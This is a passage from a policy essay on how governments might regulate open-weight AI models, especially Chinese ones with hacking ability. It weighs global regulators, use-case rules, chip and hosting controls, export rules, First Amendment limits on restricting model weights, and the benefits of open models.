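The hacking figures come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to be narrowing.

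This gap is roughly how long restrictions on closed models can keep an ability away from criminals. The House committee reports that in September 2026 an American developer found that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from the public in April. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a useful period of about five months to repair their systems.

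### Trying the three options

A global regulator would have to act before a developer publishes, and it would need China as a member. Suppose ten developers, five American and five Chinese, can each train a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of publishing it. The probability that at least one does is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent.

Even if an agency reliably stopped the five American developers, the probability of at least one release would still be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, and one release would give everyone the model.

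Import bans like those that Trager and colleagues propose would not stop Airbnb from downloading Qwen, though governments could still block other Chinese goods. China's proposed international organisation would give members access to models, which would spread open weights further. Still, President Xi Jinping has called for better safeguards against losing control of AI, and Chen's tiers would restrict much the same models that a global regulator would be concerned with.

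Use-case rules work fairly well for these models because they don't depend on where a model comes from. An employer in New York City that ranks applicants with Qwen needs the same bias audit as one that uses ChatGPT. The employer may find it harder to get documents or help from a developer that has never sold it anything, but the city can still fine the employer for skipping the audit.

These rules do nothing about someone who uses a model secretly. In late September and early October 2026, hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks. The House committee relays reports that the hackers used a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A law on how banks use AI would have applied to the banks but not to the hackers.

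With no regulation, the developer decides whether and when to release a model's weights. In August, Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai was more careful than it had to be, but two weeks is short compared with the months that defenders had with Mythos. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims could seldom tell which model was used to attack them.

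### Chips, hosts and government contracts

Officials can still control some of what people need to run a model, most obviously chips, but a criminal could run one on only a few. Webster points out that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to operate at full capacity, which a criminal does not need. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so four could hold the model, and a server with eight would leave room for it to work. Eight chips cost about $250,000 at the price Scher and colleagues use, or $24 an hour to rent from a cloud company at $3 each. Even the MIRI treaty, the strictest proposal for tracking chips, would not cover so few chips.

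Export controls on chips slow Chinese companies' training of new models, but they also give those companies a reason to publish their models' weights. A developer that is short of chips struggles to serve customers and train new models at the same time. If it publishes the weights, customers can run the model on their own hardware.

Cloud companies and download sites are a better place to intervene. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on open models, argues that companies that provide access are often best placed to deal with misuse. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who attacks a hospital. A download site can remove a dangerous model, but not the copies people already have. In September, Lawfare described a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models and reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent,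 had said sanctions were "on the table". If American sites stopped hosting the files, foreign sites could still host them.

The committees also recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This would affect any company that wants government contracts, but it would be hard to enforce because someone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. The committees cite Huawei as a warning, since Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American phone networks. Barring contractors from using Chinese models would reduce that kind of dependence, but it would not make the models less dangerous in the hands of hackers who download them.

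### Are weights speech?

Ordinary export controls work poorly on Chinese models because they govern what leaves the United States, while these models enter it. Export controls could in principle stop an American developer from publishing a model. But the Biden administration's January 2025 rule on exporting weights exempted models whose weights were already public, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still help if the government applies them at the right points.

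A law against publishing weights might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly give instructions to machines, whereas programmers also use source code to express ideas to one another. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, takes the opposite side, arguing for a standard that would require the government to have a compelling reason and choose the least restrictive way of acting on it.

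In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that the public's right to receive information, whatever its source, covers what models write. The Supreme Court extended this right to foreign propaganda in 1965, when it struck down a law that made the post office hold communist mail from abroad until the addressee asked for it.

The government's best recent precedent is the TikTok case of January 2025, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data. The committees accept that running models in the United States substantially reduces this risk, so the Court's reason is much weaker for a model on Airbnb's American servers. The government would need another reason, such as the model's hacking ability.

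Requiring a licence before publication would be the riskiest approach, because courts are especially hostile to laws that make people ask permission to speak. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. Those protections would probably mean published criteria and quick review by a judge.

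### What openness is good for

More than 230 technology companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter in 2026 against broad restrictions on open models. They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models and Microsoft rents out servers, so both have a commercial interest in openness, but the argument is still a good one. For example, Legion LegalTech lost access to Fable in the middle of its projects, which could not have happened if the model's weights had been on its own computers.

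Open models also serve people whom large companies neglect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who use a model on a phone without a signal to diagnose disease in cassava leaves, and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. Neither needs a frontier model, so restricting only the most dangerous weights would not affect them.

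The letter compares open models with open-source software, where outsiders find flaws and everyone benefits from the fixes. The comparison works for flaws that endanger users, who will want to install the fix, but not for a missing safeguard against making weapons, because someone who wants to make one can keep using the old version.

### Do strict rules push people to open models?

If regulation makes closed models more expensive or less useful, some customers will switch to open ones. Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed one. If a task costs $10 on the closed model and $6 on the open one, a rule that added 1 percent to the closed model's cost would widen the difference from $4.00 to $4.10, which would probably change few decisions. The House committee attributes the popularity of Chinese models to cost, customisation and performance rather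 than to American rules.

Sudden shutdowns and clumsy safeguards could matter more. A customer who has lost a model overnight may pay for one they can run themselves. A programmer whose harmless requests keep hitting Fable's new filter may try Kimi, though criminals have the strongest reason to switch.

Restricting American open models would have a more direct effect, because the nearest substitutes are Chinese. Just Security warns that shutting down development of the American models would redirect the spread of open AI towards China without slowing Chinese progress. Congress has been considering a bill that would instead promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

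Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* proposes that governments allow open models but require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks. Testing before publication matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot correct a mistake in copies that others have downloaded. The US government could require this of Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open model. For Moonshot and Z.ai, the requirement would have to come from the Chinese government, or from the government of a foreign market they did not want to lose.
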